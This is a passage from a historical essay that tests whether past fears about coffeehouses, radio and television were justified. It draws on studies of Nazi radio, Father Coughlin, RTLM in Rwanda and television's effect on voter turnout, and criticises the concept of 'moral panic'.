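Closing the coffeehouses would probably not have stopped the story of the Popish Plot from spreading, because taverns displayed the same broadsides. Restricting people to official news would probably not have protected them either, since judges and members of Parliament were among those who endorsed Oates. Francis North, a chief justice, had advised Charles II in January 1676 that coffeehouses might count as a common nuisance. He later sat as a judge at the Old Bailey, where courts tried Catholics whom Oates had accused, and came to think that merely "laying down facts" would not correct the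 public's false beliefs.

Coffeehouses were plausibly one of several causes, but nobody seems to have estimated their share. The Plot only loosely vindicates Charles, who had warned of reports that defamed his government. Oates instead claimed that the king was the intended victim, and the king's own courts condemned the accused.

### Was the king right about opposition?

Charles's best-founded fear was that coffeehouses would help his opponents organize. He knew that a republican club was meeting at Miles's coffeehouse even in early 1660, when his return was already certain. The 1675 pamphlet came from the circle of the earl of Shaftesbury, who soon became the leading Whig, and coffeehouses helped it find readers. In January 1681, magistrates in Wiltshire closed William Pearce's coffeehouse because he displayed seditious pamphlets there every day, but he had his licence back within six months.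 Once "Whig" and "Tory" became party names, each party had its own coffeehouses.

So this warning proved at least partly right, but it is harder to say how much difference the coffeehouses made. Ralph Verney, another skeptic about the ban, predicted that Englishmen would go on meeting "though they take nothing but tobacco". Opponents of the court also had grievances that did not depend on coffeehouses, above all a Catholic heir to the throne and French influence. The king's side used the coffeehouses too, partly because they were convenient places to watch dissidents. Shapin describes the London coffeehouses of the 1670s and 1680s as swarming with informants, many of them the owners, and some parishes and city wards held official meetings in them.

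The ban never took effect, so this case is easier to judge than one in which people acted on the warning. If opposition had not developed, nobody could have claimed that closing the coffeehouses prevented it. The promises Charles extracted from the keepers may have had some effect, but Cowan finds that business soon went on much as before.

### How a royal grievance became a panic

Some of Charles's supporters thought events had proved him right. Roger North, who died in 1734, regretted that the king had failed to close the coffeehouses and wrote that "the mischief is arrived to perfection", with people openly teaching treason and atheism in them. Whig historians saw the coffeehouses' survival as a victory. James Ralph wrote in 1744 that the government had wanted to "extinguish the light of reason", and in the nineteenth century Thomas Babington Macaulay praised coffeehouses as the chief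 outlets of London's public opinion. North and Macaulay agreed that coffeehouses had given people a place to criticize the government, but only North thought this was a disaster. Macaulay's view that it was progress prevailed, so Charles's forecast came to look like a tyrant's delusion even though it was accurate.

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas gave the favorable view its most influential form in 1962. He argued that in the coffeehouses and periodicals of late seventeenth- and eighteenth-century London, private people began to reason together about public affairs, which put a new kind of pressure on the authorities. He called this the public sphere, where in principle arguments counted regardless of the speaker's rank. He conceded that the coffeehouses never fully lived up to this ideal, but thought it was "at least consequential" (quoted in Engelsberg Ideas' *Jürgen Habermas’ lost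 world*).

Cowan revised this account in a later book, reviewed by Shapin, where he writes that it was "difficult to find this ideal public sphere in the real coffee houses". At the Amsterdam, for example, Oates got into a brawl in which dishes of hot coffee flew around the room. Cowan also argues that coffeehouses survived largely because they fitted into the existing system of licences and local government, and that even the most tolerant of Charles's subjects did not defend a right to spread false news. Robertson (2020) notes that scholars have endorsed and attacked Habermas in equal measure, but concludes that a public sphere did develop along the lines he described.

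Celebratory accounts of coffeehouses remain popular. Clague (2026), in *For a penny, one could buy entry into a new way of thinking*, credits coffeehouse conversation with helping to shape the modern world. In the 2010s, journalists began to cite the old fears as precedents for worries about social media, though they did not all choose the same fears. Standage compared the complaints about idleness with worries about Facebook at work, and answered that coffeehouses were "crucibles of creativity". That may be a fair reply to Wood, but it does not address the fear of false reports.

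In late 2016, during an argument over fake news, Malik's *Before Facebook Was the Coffee House* called Charles II's alarm about coffeehouses the "coffee house panic" and used it to warn against censorship. The warning is sound, since Charles tried to silence true reports along with false ones, but a bad remedy does not show that the danger was imaginary. Malik grants that fake news has a long history and gives many examples, but they begin with a newspaper hoax of 1835 and leave out the Popish Plot, a deadly fabrication that came soon after the king's alarm.

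Who gave the warning also matters. Charles was right that coffeehouses gave his opponents a place to gather, but everything he said about them is easy to dismiss as a pretext because he wanted subjects who did not discuss his government. As with Sousa's financial interest, that motive is a reason to check his claims. Habermas, who wanted citizens to argue with one another, shared Charles's view that a new place for talk was damaging public life. In 2022 he warned that social media had broken public debate into echo chambers where nobody challenges an opinion.

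## Fears about radio, from the 1930s to the studies of its effects

Regular radio broadcasting began in the United States in 1920 and in Germany in 1923. A politician or preacher could now speak to millions of people at once in their homes. Critics of radio worried that one person could address so many people without being interrupted, whereas Charles II had worried about what his subjects said to one another in coffeehouses.

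### What critics feared

In 1924, when Germany had fewer than half a million registered listeners, the interior minister Karl Jarres argued that the state should regulate radio because of the risk of uncontrolled political influence on the masses. The government then took a majority stake in the agency that produced political news and made its editors follow the official line (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, 2015).

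By the late 1930s Americans could point to Hitler and Charles Coughlin as men who used radio much as Jarres had feared. Hitler's government controlled every German station. Coughlin, a Catholic priest in Michigan, attacked bankers, communists and Jews in weekly broadcasts. The new Institute for Propaganda Analysis (1938) published materials to help students and adult groups analyze current propaganda.

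On 30 October 1938 the actor and director Orson Welles broadcast on CBS radio an adaptation of H. G. Wells's novel *The War of the Worlds* that told the Martian invasion partly through fake news bulletins. Newspapers reported the next morning that the nation had panicked. Dorothy Thompson, a *New York Herald Tribune* columnist whom the Nazis had expelled from Germany in 1934, accepted these reports. She wrote that Welles had unwittingly shown how a few voices and sound effects could make masses of people believe something absurd, and that Hitler exploited the same weakness. The first lesson she drew was that no political body must ever get a monopoly of radio. In *Terror on the Airwaves*, an article for the Marxist magazine *New Masses*, Scott (1938) also connected the broadcast to Hitler. He said it had "proved up to the hilt" the maxim that people will believe a big enough lie.

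Thompson's claim that listeners would believe almost anything depended on their having panicked over the Martian broadcast. She also claimed that a monopoly of radio was dangerous, which could be true even if nobody had panicked, so the two claims need to be checked separately.

### What happened on the night of the broadcast

The *New York Times* ran the headline "Radio Listeners in Panic, Taking War Drama as Fact". Papers also blamed the play for suicide attempts and a fatal heart attack, but nobody ever confirmed these reports. The Federal Communications Commission announced an inquiry, and a congressman promised a bill to control such broadcasts.

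Hadley Cantril, a Princeton psychologist who sat on the advisory board of the Institute for Propaganda Analysis, made the story academically respectable. In *The Invasion from Mars* (1940), he estimated that six million people had heard the play and that about 1.2 million of them were frightened or disturbed. He relied on an opinion poll taken some six weeks after the broadcast, in which about 28 percent of listeners said they had taken the play for news, and about 70 percent of those said it had frightened or disturbed them. By then, respondents had been reading for weeks about a national panic. Fischhoff's work on memories of Nixon's trips suggests that such news could change how people remembered their own reactions.

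Cantril's estimate of the audience was probably too high. A ratings service surveyed 5,000 households that night and found only 2 percent tuned to Welles, who was competing with a popular ventriloquist on NBC. Even if 2 percent of all 130 million Americans had been listening, the audience would have been 2.6 million, less than half of Cantril's figure. According to The Daily Beast's *The ‘War of the Worlds’ Panic Is a Myth* (2015), A. Brad Schwartz, who wrote a book on the broadcast, found that Cantril had also deliberately put too many frightened people in his interview sample and disregarded survey answers from those who had recognized the play as fiction.

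Cantril's own figures are not evidence of a mass panic. In the BBC's *The Halloween myth of the War of the Worlds panic* (2011), the media historian W. Joseph Campbell points out that most of Cantril's listeners were not upset, and that being "disturbed" by a play is not the same as panicking. He also notes that newspapers reported no deaths or serious injuries that they could tie to the broadcast, though a nationwide panic would surely have caused many.

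The story of mass panic over *The War of the Worlds* was still being told on the broadcast's 75th anniversary. A PBS documentary in October 2013 said that "upwards of a million people" had believed in the invasion, if only briefly (quoted in History News Network's *The Myth of the War of the Worlds Panic*). That same week, Socolow and Pooley (2013) argued in *The Myth of the War of the Worlds Panic* that almost nobody had been fooled. PBS also reported their view, in *The legend of the 'War of the Worlds'* (2013). In *When Historians Traffic in Fake News*, Pooley and Socolow (2018) concluded that, on a generous reading, fewer than 50 Americans panicked enough to flee outside.

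Nobody can know exactly how many people fled, because some may have left no record. Some listeners were certainly frightened. Schwartz read 1,400 letters about the play, and most praised or defended Welles, but people who write to a director are not a fair sample of his audience. Still, the newspapers greatly exaggerated the reaction, and "panic" is the wrong word for what most listeners experienced.

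### Did newspapers invent the panic to hurt radio?

Many people now describe the story of the panic as a newspaper smear against radio. Pessimists Archive, a project that collects old scares about technology, argues in the Freethink article *“War of the Worlds” didn’t panic America. Newspapers did* that the papers largely manufactured the hysteria to protect their advertising revenue. It takes this explanation from Pooley and Socolow, and adds that the real panic was among newspaper editors, who had "a sort of radio derangement syndrome".

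Newspapers competed with radio for advertising, and some editors enjoyed scolding it. The *New York Times* wrote that radio "has not mastered itself or the material it uses". The trade journal *Editor and Publisher* complained that radio had not yet proved competent to deliver news.

Schwartz doubts the motive because newspaper circulation rose as radio became popular, so broadcast news may have increased the appetite for print. His evidence doesn't settle the matter, since a paper can gain readers while losing advertisers. But Campbell describes a more ordinary way the error could have arisen. Most papers printed dispatches from wire services such as the Associated Press, which inferred widespread fear from a few scattered anecdotes. Editors who received such a dispatch late on a Sunday night could have printed it in good faith, then written hostile editorials because they believed it.

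The smear theory therefore needs evidence of intent, such as letters between publishers, beyond the hostile editorials. The theory also changes the lesson drawn from the episode. Once people treat the newspapers' alarm about one play as the panic itself, they can easily dismiss everyone who feared radio in the 1930s, including those who were thinking of Hitler and Coughlin.

### How signal strength can show what radio did

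To measure Coughlin's influence, economists compare places rather than listeners and non-listeners, because many listeners probably agreed with him already. They use engineering software to predict how well each place could receive a station, based on the transmitter's location, power and frequency and the terrain.

Broadcasters put transmitters near the audiences they wanted, so distance from a transmitter is less random than whether a hill blocks the signal. Suppose two villages are equally far from a transmitter and equally high, but a hilltop blocks the signal to one of them. If the hill affects that village's politics only by blocking the radio, researchers can measure the effect of the broadcasts by looking at later differences between the villages in many such pairs.

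That condition can fail, because a hill that blocks a signal might also slow traders or soldiers. Researchers therefore control for features such as altitude and distance to towns, and check whether places with good reception already differed from other places before the broadcasts began. They can also run a placebo test, which looks for an effect where there should be none, for example from a station that broadcast something else.

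### German radio before and after January 1933

Much of Germany is too flat to rely on hills alone for the comparison, so Adena and colleagues also used distance from transmitters, and controlled for population, nearness to large cities and earlier voting. Their study is strong because the content of the broadcasts changed twice. Radio carried almost no politics until 1929, when the elected governments of the Weimar Republic began to broadcast political news and speeches in their own favor. They kept the Nazis almost entirely off the air. After President Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933, the Nazis took over the stations and shut out every party except their coalition partner. Hitler, who had never had access to radio before, spoke on it 16 times in five weeks.

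The researchers compared the Nazi vote across more than 900 districts. In 1930, each extra percentage point of households predicted to subscribe to radio reduced the Nazi gain by about 0.22 points. Multiplying this by the average predicted subscription rate of 18.8 percent gives a national reduction of 4.1 points. In March 1933, each extra percentage point of subscriptions instead increased the Nazi gain by about 0.13 points.

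| Election | Political content of radio | Nazi vote | Estimated Nazi vote without radio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1928 | Almost none | 2.6% | No detectable effect |
| September 1930 | For the Weimar government | 18.2% | 22.3% |
| March 1933 | For the Nazis | 43.9% | 41.0% |

The reversal makes other explanations less likely. When the researchers used the signal strength of a single year for both elections, they still found that radio reduced the Nazi vote in 1930 and increased it in 1933. To explain this, a hidden difference between districts would have to have hurt the Nazis in 1930 and helped them three years later. However, the 1933 figure combines the effects of two changes, the end of anti-Nazi speeches and the start of Nazi ones. Some of the gain may have come from voters whom the earlier broadcasts had dissuaded from voting Nazi.

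The Nazis reached office with little help from radio, although Joseph Goebbels, Hitler's propaganda minister, claimed in August 1933 that they could not have taken power without it. They had won 37.3 percent of the vote in July 1932 with almost no airtime, and Hitler became chancellor through a deal among politicians. Radio helped them once he was in office. The 2.9 points it added to their vote in March 1933 were about a quarter of their gain since November, in a campaign that also involved arrests and street violence. The Nazis and their nationalist allies together won just under 52 percent, so radio may have given them their majority, but they still needed other parties' votes for the law that let Hitler rule by decree.

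Radio did more damage once the dictatorship was established. People in places with a stronger signal sent more antisemitic letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer*, and the authorities deported more Jews from those places before 1942, while deportations still depended largely on denunciations by neighbors. The effect was largest in towns with a long history of antisemitism, which the researchers measured partly by whether residents had attacked local Jews during the Black Death of 1348–50. In towns that had Jewish residents then but no such attacks, the broadcasts reduced both letters and deportations.

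So Thompson was wrong to think radio could make people believe anything. The researchers estimate that the Nazi campaign of 1933 persuaded 9.8 percent of the audience it could have won over, while the Weimar government's message in 1930 persuaded 36.8 percent, though it is easier to talk people out of voting for a party than into it. Thompson's fear of a monopoly was much better founded. The German government had acted on Jarres's warning by putting radio under state control, and in late 1932 it tightened that control by bringing the regional companies under the interior ministry. State control kept the Nazis off the air while their opponents governed, then gave them the whole network within weeks of their taking office.

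### Father Coughlin and the election of 1936

Coughlin did not control a state and had to buy airtime. He began with children's programs in the 1920s, turned to politics during the Depression, and at his peak reached almost 30 million listeners a week. In an April 1938 Gallup poll, about 30 percent of respondents outside the South said they had listened to him regularly before the 1936 election. Coughlin supported Franklin Roosevelt in 1932, but by 1936 he was attacking Roosevelt and promoting William Lemke, the candidate of the small Union Party.

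Wang (2021), in *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion*, calculated the signal that each of 1,978 counties outside the South would have received, both with its actual terrain and without hills or other obstacles. Holding the obstacle-free signal constant isolates the effect of the terrain. A signal stronger by one standard deviation, a measure of typical variation, reduced Roosevelt's share of the vote by about 2.4 percentage points, from an average of 57 percent. The result was almost the same when Wang dropped all counties within 100 miles of a station. Including the South cut the estimate to 1.4 points, with too much uncertainty to rule out zero by the usual standard.

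In the American Economic Association's *Demagoguery on the airwaves* (2021), Wang estimates that Coughlin turned 28 percent of his listeners against Roosevelt. Wang compares this persuasion rate with about 11 percent for Fox News. Outside heavily Catholic counties, nearly all the votes Coughlin moved went to the Republican, Alf Landon, and hardly any to Lemke, the candidate Coughlin backed. Roosevelt still won 46 of the 48 states.

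Coughlin's broadcasts also seem to have helped American fascists. By 1940, cities with better reception were more likely to have a branch of the German-American Bund, a pro-Nazi organization. Wang found no such relationship for the Bund's predecessor in 1934, before Coughlin's antisemitism became prominent, which suggests that the later content was responsible. Places with more exposure to his broadcasts also bought fewer war bonds during the Second World War.

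### Radio in the Rwandan genocide

Between April and July 1994, extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority organized the killing of at least half a million members of the Tutsi minority. Few people had television and many could not read, so radio was the main source of news. The station RTLM, which Hutu extremists had founded the year before, called Tutsis cockroaches, urged listeners to kill them, and made clear that the new government would not punish anyone who did.

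Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, used the way the country's many hills blocked RTLM's signal to estimate how much of the violence the station caused. RTLM had only two transmitters, one on a mountain and one in the capital. He calculated the share of each of 1,065 villages that could receive it and compared this with the number of people local courts later prosecuted. He compared villages only within the same commune, a small administrative district, and controlled for altitude and distance from the transmitters. Within communes, reception was unrelated to the other village characteristics he could measure, such as population and distance to a main road.

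In a village with full coverage, courts prosecuted about 62 to 69 percent more people than in a similar village with none. He estimates from such comparisons that RTLM caused roughly 51,000 people to participate, about 10 percent of the total, and that it caused 29 percent of the violence by organized militias. Most of the effect on militia violence came through neighboring villages, apparently because militia members who had heard the broadcasts recruited others nearby. He found no such effect for Radio Rwanda, the government station, which was much less extreme.

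Gordon Danning disputes this result in *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that ‘hate speech’ causes violence*, published by FIRE, an American free-speech group. He objects that reception is not the same as listening, since Rwandans often gathered where the signal was good, and many farmed on slopes, where reception was better than in the valleys. One militia member would listen on the roof of his shop, then climb down and tell people what he had heard. Danning also found that adding a village's reception to the other variables in the original model barely improved predictions of its level of violence.

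Danning's first objection is right about listening habits, but it probably does not help his case. If people in villages with poor reception heard RTLM anyway, then villages with good and poor reception differed less in their exposure to the station than in their reception, and comparing them would tend to understate its effect. The objection would be stronger if villages with good reception also differed in some other way that made violence more likely, but his examples do not show that.

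The prediction test is good evidence against the view that radio was the main cause. It is weaker evidence against an estimate of 10 percent, because radio could cause some of the violence even if other factors explain nearly all the variation between villages. Danning says his result does not prove that RTLM had no effect, and he accepts that some broadcasts told killers where to find their victims.

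Interviews with perpetrators fit a modest estimate of radio's effect. The political scientist Scott Straus questioned more than 200 of them, and most said that radio was not the main reason they had joined in, though he concluded that it had spurred on some hard-liners who then recruited others. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and violence in the Rwandan genocide II* points out that such an estimate cannot refute Straus's view that the messages mattered only in a wider context of violence. Rwanda was in a civil war, and the army and militias killed Hutus who refused to cooperate. The same broadcasts might have had little effect in a peaceful country.

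In this case, Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the United Nations force in Rwanda, gave a precise warning when he urged other countries to jam RTLM during the genocide. American officials estimated that this would cost about $4 million, and the State Department decided against it. Opponents argued that jamming would violate Rwanda's sovereignty and freedom of speech.

### Did removing Coughlin avert a harm?

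In 1939 the American broadcasters' national association adopted a code that stopped stations from selling airtime for controversial opinions, and Coughlin was off the air by the following year. If his broadcasts were becoming more dangerous, the code may have prevented some harm, and people who know that America never became fascist may underestimate how justified the fear of him was.

The best evidence for this is that the effect on the Bund appeared only after Coughlin's antisemitism became prominent, so a few more years of such broadcasts would plausibly have won the Bund more support. But the period was short, because the United States entered the war in December 1941 and Coughlin's bishop ordered him to stop his political activity in 1942. The code also did not undo his earlier influence. Wang finds that the counties most exposed to him remained less favorable to the Democrats after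 he left the air. The code therefore probably averted little harm, and nobody has measured how much, whereas the harm he did before 1940 can be counted without speculating about what might have happened.

### The radio scare that people remember

In the 1930s, people who feared demagogues and state propaganda on the radio were at least partly right. The fear that the public would believe in Martians was mostly wrong, but the story of a mass panic over the 1938 "War of the Worlds" broadcast became much more famous. The media scholar Jeffrey Sconce, quoted by Poynter, explains the story's appeal by saying that "we need a cautionary tale about the power of media". Because the story is short, funny and false, it now works equally well as a cautionary tale about people who worry about the media.

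Coughlin, by contrast, had faded enough by 1996 for the publisher of Warren's biography *Radio Priest* to present his career as forgotten history. Rwanda is still remembered, and Straus, in *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, describes it as a textbook case of how hate speech can spark genocide. But people usually classify it as hate speech, so a list of old fears about new technologies can easily include Welles and omit RTLM. Such a list makes the fear of radio look like a false alarm, even though broadcasts took votes from Roosevelt, helped Hitler consolidate his power, and probably drew tens of thousands of Rwandans into killing their neighbors.

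## Television and the arrival of the term "moral panic", 1950 to 2020

By 1960, 87 percent of American households had a television set, and they watched it for more than five hours a day on average. Most of the public alarm about television concerned violence and children. Other critics thought television made people worse citizens, and economists have since found good evidence for part of this claim. In 1972 the sociologist Stanley Cohen popularized the phrase "moral panic", which people now use to dismiss public worries of almost any kind.

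### Television and civic life

The early forecasts about television and politics were hopeful. *Television and Voter Turnout* (Gentzkow, 2006) quotes two CBS executives. In 1960, Sig Mickelson expected an "infinite broadening of the democratic process", and two years later Frank Stanton spoke of a "new direct and sensitive link" between Washington and the people. A track record that lists only warnings leaves out failed hopes like these.

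The best-known critics came later. Neil Postman argued in *Amusing Ourselves to Death* (1985) that television was turning politics, news and other serious matters into entertainment. The political scientist Robert Putnam argued in *Bowling Alone* (2000) that Americans had withdrawn from community life, partly because of television. Both men mostly described a change they thought had already happened, so their claims, like Gessner's complaint about the number of books, are hard to count as forecasts. But others could test their claim that television was a cause.

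Comparing heavy viewers with light ones would prove little, as with radio listeners, so Gentzkow used accidents in the timing of television's arrival. The United States licensed commercial television in July 1941, then halted station construction during the war. In September 1948 the regulator froze new licences because stations were interfering with one another's signals, and it lifted the freeze in April 1952. Some places therefore got television more than ten years after others.

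Large, rich cities mostly got television first, and their voting habits might have changed for other reasons. But a big-city station could reach homes about 100 miles away. Newton County, Indiana, had no sizable towns and 27 people per square mile, yet it belonged to the Chicago television market. Gentzkow could compare rural counties like it with similar counties too far from a big city to get television early. He used election returns from 3,081 counties.

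Each year of television reduced turnout in midterm elections by about 0.2 percentage points, or about two points per decade. In presidential years the estimate was 0.07 points a year, too small to distinguish from zero. Gentzkow also divided the counties into thirds by population, income, education and three other characteristics, and estimated the effect in each third. The effect was negative in all 18 groups and statistically significant in 17.

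The total effect by 1970 depends heavily on what one assumes about how it varied. Outside the South, Gentzkow's estimates were:

| Assumption about television's effect | Reduction in midterm turnout | Reduction in presidential turnout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same in every county, constant over time | 4.1 points | 1.3 points |
| Different between counties, constant over time | 9.5 points | 6.2 points |
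| Different between counties, changing over time | 5.6 points | 3.1 points |

He prefers the last version, in which television accounts for about half of the fall in midterm turnout since the 1950s and about a quarter of the fall in presidential turnout, but he advises "a great deal of caution" about these figures. The direction of the midterm effect is much more certain than its size.

Gentzkow's explanation is that television drew people away from newspapers and radio, which carried more political news. Until 1963 the evening news on NBC and CBS lasted 15 minutes, and the text of a national newscast from the 1950s would have filled three columns of a newspaper's front page. Network radio carried about seven times as much scheduled news as network television. In a 1952 survey, people in counties with television were less likely to be able to name the candidates for Congress.

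If this explanation is right, turnout should have fallen most where one station's area included many congressional districts, because the station could not cover every race. Gentzkow found this pattern in midterm elections but not in presidential ones, as he had predicted. But the number of districts had no clear effect on how much survey respondents knew. Radio seems to have raised turnout in the 1930s, perhaps because people can read a newspaper while they listen.

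This supports Putnam's suspicion of television better than Postman's argument. Postman objected to how television presented politics. If Gentzkow is right, turnout fell largely because people who were watching something else got less political news, especially about local races. His study therefore vindicates Postman only loosely.

### Entertainment television and votes for Berlusconi

Research on Italy comes closer to Postman's subject. In *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV*, Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2019) studied the commercial channels of Silvio Berlusconi, a businessman who later became prime minister. Italy banned private television until 1976. In the early 1980s Berlusconi assembled three channels, later known as Mediaset, partly by buying local stations and their transmitters. The channels reached about half the population with a good signal by 1985, and 98 percent by the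 end of 1990.

Mediaset broadcast soap operas, action series, cartoons, quizzes and sport, but no newscasts until 1991. Berlusconi announced his party, Forza Italia, in December 1993. Households with early access had therefore watched years of entertainment on his channels before he entered politics. The researchers estimated the effect the same way as the radio studies of Coughlin and Rwanda, using how terrain affected the signal in each municipality.

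In the working paper that preceded the article, Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2017) estimated that municipalities with access before 1985 gave Forza Italia about one percentage point more of the vote in 1994. The difference lasted through five elections, until 2008. It was close to 10 points among people who first received the channels before age 10 or at 55 and over, the two groups that watched most. By 2013 Berlusconi's advantage had disappeared, but the same municipalities gave more votes to the Five Star Movement, an anti-establishment party.

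The effect seems to have worked differently on the young and the old. People exposed as children did worse as adults on literacy and numeracy tests, took less interest in politics, and were less active in voluntary associations. Older viewers became attached to the channels and later watched their newscasts, which favored Berlusconi. So for older people, some of the effect may have come from biased news in the 1990s rather than the entertainment of the 1980s.

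One percentage point may understate the channels' effect, because nearly everyone had them by 1990 and the comparison captures only a few extra years of viewing. Whether more votes for Berlusconi count as a harm depends on a person's politics, but almost anyone would count lower literacy, lower numeracy and a decline in civic activity as losses. Naím (2019), in *Junk TV is more toxic than we thought*, used the study to argue that mindless television can have "dire consequences". That phrase is too strong for the overall effect on votes, but easier to defend for the effects on the children.

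Television's effect on civic life is the best-supported example of a normalized harm in the history covered so far. Television was probably one of the causes of a fall in midterm turnout, so the claim that it weakened civic life is at least partly right. People noticed the fall and wrote many books about it, but they kept buying sets. American households watched for more than six hours a day by 1975, up from four and a half in 1950. Hardly anyone now proposes doing anything about television to protect democracy.

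### Comic books and television violence

The comic-book scare of the 1950s fits the label "panic" much better. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham wrote that comics were "contributing factors to many children's maladjustments". Orben quotes him comparing children to plants in a garden, where a good gardener who finds a pest will "spray the whole field". The sociologist C. Wright Mills praised Wertham's book in the *New York Times*, and Wertham's work helped bring about restrictions on the content of comics. In 2012 the researcher Carol Tilley reported that Wertham had altered his evidence.

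Altered evidence does not prove that comics were harmless, and the claim that they were "contributing factors" is modest enough to be hard to refute. But Wertham needed good evidence to justify restricting a whole medium, and he did not have it. The restrictions also did not produce the hoped-for benefit. *Television on Television Violence*, an essay published by the Boston public broadcaster GBH, notes that violent crime in the United States doubled during the 1960s. Comics might still have had some small effect, but they can't have been a main cause of violence if it rose so much after the restrictions.

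Many adults now blamed television instead. A campaign group in Los Angeles classed *Robin Hood* as objectionable because the characters shot arrows "at the slightest provocation", and it called *Superman* "poison mental food". In 1961 Senator Thomas Dodd held hearings on television violence. In 1968 Nicholas Johnson, a member of the Federal Communications Commission, listed school dropouts, broken families, mental illness, alcoholism and suicide to a national inquiry into violence, then said that television's influence was a common ingredient in many of the country's social ills.

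The evidence was much weaker than these statements suggest. Orben points out that important studies had already found that television did not increase aggression. A 1972 report to the US Surgeon General found preliminary signs of a causal link between violent programs and aggressive behavior, but only in some children already predisposed to aggression, and only in some settings. Johnson exaggerated, but the report still gave some reason for concern, so it isn't fair to call the fear either a panic or vindicated.

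A list of old fears that mentions television only in connection with Superman and juvenile delinquency leaves out the better-supported fear about its effect on civic life. Similarly, a list that mentions radio only in connection with "The War of the Worlds" leaves out Coughlin and RTLM.

### From Mods and Rockers to the media

Cohen's book *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972) is about the reaction to skirmishes between two youth groups, the Mods and the Rockers, at English seaside resorts in the early 1960s, not about technology. *Moral Panic Analysis* (Critcher, 2008) summarizes how Cohen thought such reactions develop. Newspapers exaggerate what happened, predict that worse will follow, and turn a word like "Mod" into a symbol of threat. Campaigners, police, courts and politicians then demand action, which usually leads to a new law or stricter enforcement. A "folk devil" is the person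 or group that the public comes to see as embodying the threat.

In 1994 the sociologists Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda listed five criteria for recognizing a moral panic:

- Concern: people worry more than before about how some group behaves.
- Hostility: they treat that group as an enemy of respectable society.
- Consensus: a substantial part of society agrees that the threat is real and serious.
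- Disproportion: the concern is greater than the actual harm would justify.
- Volatility: the alarm appears suddenly and fades quickly.

Most fears about media fit this list badly. Television is not a group of people, and the worry about civic life had no obvious villain. That worry was also slow and rather bookish, with little volatility. Goode later wrote that it is difficult to imagine a moral panic without a folk devil, which alone would exclude many of the episodes that people now call moral panics about technology.

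The Danish media scholar Kirsten Drotner proposed a separate concept, the "media panic". In her definition, as quoted by GBH, the media start and carry an emotional discussion that presents a medium as simply good or bad. The participants are adults, many of them teachers, librarians, critics or scholars with a professional stake in the matter, and they mainly discuss children and young people. A single case often sets off the discussion, which peaks with some public or professional intervention and fades when the problem seems to have been solved.

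In October 1973, for example, six teenagers in Boston forced Evelyn Wagler to pour gasoline over herself, then set her on fire. She died soon afterwards. Two nights before the attack, a local station had shown *Fuzz*, a film set in Boston in which a man is set on fire, and the police commissioner blamed the film. Within about a week, public television brought local station executives together to discuss their responsibility for violence. GBH treats the reaction as a media panic, and it fits Drotner's pattern well.

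But we can't tell from the pattern whether the teenagers had copied the film. Drotner's definition, at least as GBH quotes it, does not mention disproportion, so a discussion can have every feature of a media panic even when the danger is real. The definition is useful for describing how people argue about media, but it misleads anyone who takes "panic" to mean that the medium did no harm.

### How can anyone tell that a fear is out of proportion?

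Disproportion is the one criterion of the five that distinguishes a panic from other reactions. Goode and Ben-Yehuda wrote that the whole concept rests on it. Applying it requires knowing how large the harm is, or would have been.

In *On the concept of moral panic*, Garland (2008) discusses this difficulty and accidentally illustrates it. He calls the British reaction to several fatal shootings of young people in London in early 2007 a classic moral panic, partly citing a newspaper report that murders and gun crime were decreasing, according to police figures. In an endnote he adds that murders had fallen in the last year but risen over the previous two decades. Whether the alarm was excessive therefore depends partly on whether one compares 2007 with the year before or with the 1980s.

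Even perfect crime figures would not show whether a reaction was disproportionate, because people also react to what might happen next and to what they consider wrong. Some critics conclude that a sociologist who calls a reaction disproportionate is only comparing it with his own view of the world. Garland, who is less sceptical, thinks researchers can establish facts about conduct, damage and risk reasonably well, but that people will always differ about how much a given wrong matters.

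When a medium is new, the facts about its effects are also missing. Gentzkow published his estimate of television's effect on turnout 65 years after the first commercial licences, and Durante and colleagues published theirs more than three decades after Mediaset's expansion. Until then, anyone who judged whether the civic worry was proportionate was guessing. The same will be true of any medium whose effects take decades to appear.

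Goode (2008), in *Moral panics and disproportionality*, defends the concept by returning to the American alarm over LSD in the 1960s. Some critics had argued both that nobody can measure whether concern is proportionate to a threat and that the concern about LSD was a reasonable response to the danger. Goode replies that these two claims contradict each other. He is right about those critics, but his reply doesn't answer someone who claims only that the measurement is impossible.

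His stronger argument is that we can compare similar harms. Drinking during pregnancy is known to harm babies but caused little outrage, while "crack baby" syndrome, which turned out to be false, received enormous attention in the late 1980s. This comparison shows that public concern does not follow harm closely, though some of the gap may come from too little concern about alcohol. Such comparisons also require decent knowledge of both harms, which people lack when a medium is new.

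Goode also lists signs that a reaction may be out of proportion. People circulate horror stories that turn out to be false, treat rare outcomes as typical, use words such as "plague" and "holocaust", and propose laws that suspend ordinary rights. The LSD alarm had many of these signs. In 1966 the head of a New Jersey drug commission called LSD a greater danger than the Vietnam War, and newspapers falsely reported that six young men had taken it and stared at the sun until they went blind. A 1967 report in *Science* that LSD damages chromosomes received far more coverage than a detailed refutation did four years later.

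These clues work well for the comic-book scare, with its altered evidence. But they measure how people talk, and people sometimes talk wildly about real dangers. Someone who used the word "holocaust" about Rwanda in April 1994 would have shown one of Goode's warning signs and been close to the truth. The worry about television and civic life had a good basis but would have shown hardly any of them. Goode presents them only as clues, so they are reasons to check the facts, which may still support the alarm.

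### "Merely a moral panic"

Garland observes that calling a reaction "merely a moral panic" has become a familiar move in public argument. In a talk the year before, Garland had called it "an essential move". People rarely apply the term to themselves while they are alarmed. It usually comes from outsiders, and it implies that the alarmed people are slightly hysterical as well as mistaken.

The term had this dismissive tone from the beginning. Garland traces it to young British sociologists of the 1960s, who were often culturally closer to drug users and rebellious teenagers than to the police. They told respectable society that it had the facts wrong and that it should moralize less. A person can accept either point and reject the other, but calling something a "moral panic" asserts both. The term is therefore well suited to value reversal, because a speaker who does not share the old moral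 objection can use it to dismiss the whole warning, including any accurate forecast in it.

Tact and sympathy also affect who uses the term and when. Garland thinks the American reaction to the attacks of 11 September 2001 met all the usual criteria for a moral panic, but several leading experts on the subject refused to call it one when a journalist interviewed them six months later. Garland believes they did not want to voice skepticism amid so much grief, although they were also unsure how great the danger was. Within about six years, other writers were applying the label.

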